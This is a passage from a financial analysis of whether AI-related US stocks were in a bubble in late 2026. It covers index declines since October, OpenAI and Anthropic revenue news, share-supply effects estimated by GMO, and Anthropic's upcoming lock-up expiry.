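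So none of the five has fully happened, and only the second is close. This counts strongly against a full-blown bubble, but less against Lamont's estimate, which allows for a milder one. He also considers 2021 a bubble, even though the Magnificent Seven were not issuing $1 trillion of shares then and CAPE was not near 80.

### The fall in share prices since October

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite both set records on 6 October. The table compares that day's closing prices, from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026), with those of 4 December, from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026):

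| Index | 6 October | 4 December | Change | Change since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,818.93 | 7,297.07 | −6.7% | +6.6% |
| Nasdaq composite | 27,599.79 | 24,186.78 | −12.4% | +4.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 51,521.28 | 50,760.79 | −1.5% | +5.6% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | 2,830.30 | 2,772.90 | −2.0% | +11.7% |

Reuters reported slightly larger falls on 30 November, of roughly 8 percent for the S&P 500 and 14 percent for the Nasdaq. The figures presumably differ because Reuters used prices from a different day, and the market was moving a lot. Troise (2026) reports in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the week to 27 November was the strongest in more than a year.

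AI shares accounted for most of the losses. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent even though more of its companies rose than fell. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, partly because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing launch. An index of chipmakers lost 6.4 percent that day, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026).

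Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 percent the same day, while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8 percent. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), another German report, attributes the difference to revenue. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI about $10 billion, so OpenAI's bad news looked good for Anthropic. Investors who distinguish between companies this way are at least paying attention to the businesses. Still, Anthropic's $1.66 trillion valuation is about 24 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter.

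### Whether the fall means there was a bubble

Some people took the November sell-off as proof of a bubble. On 23 November the economist Paul Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, compared AI shares to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. The market then had its best week in more than a year.

Krugman relies mainly on the "Buffett indicator", the total value of US shares divided by the country's yearly output, and his case doesn't depend on the fall in share prices. At the end of September the indicator was well above its dot-com peak, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. He considers two possible justifications for such high prices, that AI will speed up economic growth and that it will shift income from workers to owners. Even then, he argues, today's prices make sense only if the leading AI companies collect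 the profits. He admits he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble 20 years ago.

A fall in prices is weak evidence of a bubble because fair prices also fall when the news is bad. Suppose a share will be worth $150 if AI companies find enough paying customers and $50 if they don't, and the chances are even. A fair price is $100. If a disappointing report lowers the chance of success to 40 percent, the fair price becomes $90 (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50). The share has lost 10 percent, even though investors priced it rationally both before and after the report. Bad news about OpenAI's revenue could have lowered share prices in the same way.

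Higher interest rates can have the same effect. The yield on ten-year government bonds was about 5 percent on 4 December, even after a drop that day, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate the following week.

To show that there had been a bubble, one would need surveys and trading records from October indicating that buyers knew shares were too expensive and were counting on selling them to someone else. A much larger fall than the Nasdaq's 12.4 percent loss since October would be stronger evidence, since ordinary news rarely justifies one. The Nasdaq lost nearly 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, Kiplinger notes, although the internet went on to change commerce much as its enthusiasts had hoped.

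Lamont defines a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices, which is hard to square with a market that had peaked six weeks before he gave his estimate. He could reply that bubbles include setbacks, or that this one was already ending. His conditions for certainty would also be harder to meet if prices kept falling, because companies would postpone their IPOs and the wave of smaller listings would not arrive. He would then have less reason to become certain, just when many other people would think the crash had proved him right.

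### How new shares could lower prices

The investment firm GMO expects new shares to hold down US stock prices for years. It estimates the extra supply could push US stocks down 15 to 20 percent over the next 30 months, depending on how quickly early holders sell. It assumes holders will sell about 35 percent of SpaceX and 40 percent of Anthropic. GMO's co-founder Jeremy Grantham has been warning of a crash for years, so the firm is not neutral, but its reasoning doesn't depend on there being a bubble.

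John Pease, who runs GMO's research on asset allocation, told Reuters that investors tend to keep fixed proportions of their money in shares. This can make prices surprisingly sensitive to new supply. Suppose investors have $60 in shares and $40 in bonds and cash, and always keep 60 percent in shares. Early holders of SpaceX sell them another $1 of shares and spend the money. The investors now have $39 in bonds and cash, and shares that would be worth $61 at the old prices. For shares to make up 60 percent of the total, they must be worth $58.50. Prices have to fall by about 4 percent, although the supply of shares rose by less than 2 percent.

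In general, for investors who behave like this:

percentage fall in prices ≈ percentage rise in supply ÷ (1 − proportion of money held in shares)

At recent prices, 35 percent of SpaceX and 40 percent of Anthropic are worth about $1.4 trillion, or 1.9 percent of the market. In the example, adding that much stock would lower prices by 4 to 5 percent. Prices would fall 15 to 20 percent only if investors kept about 90 percent of their money in shares or much more stock came to market. OpenAI's IPO and further sales by the companies building data centers could provide some of that stock, but SpaceX and Anthropic alone seem unlikely to cause a fall at the top of GMO's range.

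Pease acknowledges that the effect depends on what the sellers do with the money. If they pay taxes, reduce debts or invest in private companies, the money leaves the stock market. If they buy other listed shares, most of the effect disappears.

Rising profits could also offset the extra supply. Ritter told Reuters that the market had held up largely because corporate earnings kept growing, especially at the big technology companies. If profits grow by 7 percent a year for 30 months and investors pay the same multiple of them, prices rise 18 percent. Reducing those higher prices by 15 to 20 percent would leave shares between 5 percent below and 1 percent above where they started, which is a poor return for two and a half years but not a crash. If profits were disappointing too, they would not offset the new supply.

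Lamont called issuance "a symptom of overpricing" but did not treat it as a signal to sell. He said a couple of gigantic IPOs do not have to mean "the party's over", and pointed out to Reuters that companies issued shares for years in the 1990s without stopping the bull market.

### When insiders can sell

Most of the shares GMO is worried about are still under lock-up. According to Bernstein and Cummings, lock-ups usually last six months, and employees and early investors often sell their shares once the lock-ups end. They cite a paper's finding that expiring lock-ups were one reason the dot-com bubble burst.

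Lamont's issuance figure will not rise when the lock-up ends, because he counts a company's full value as soon as it lists. But investors will then have to buy the additional shares that come up for sale. Until then, only a small part of the company is available to trade, so a fairly small number of enthusiastic buyers can set the price for all of it. Short sellers also have fewer shares to borrow.

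Holders of up to 303 million Anthropic shares may become free to sell on 15 December, the first such date for the company. At the 4 December price, those shares are worth about $38 billion. They are only 2.3 percent of the company, but they could increase the number of shares available to trade by about 27 percent.

Investors have known the date in advance, so if they are pricing the shares sensibly, the end of the restriction should not move the price much. A sharp fall without other news would suggest that the price had depended on a scarcity of shares. Any move may be hard to interpret, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December and funds that follow the index will have to buy its shares at about the same time. Chua expects new supply to be harder to absorb in 2027, as more of the lock-ups from the year's large offerings expire.
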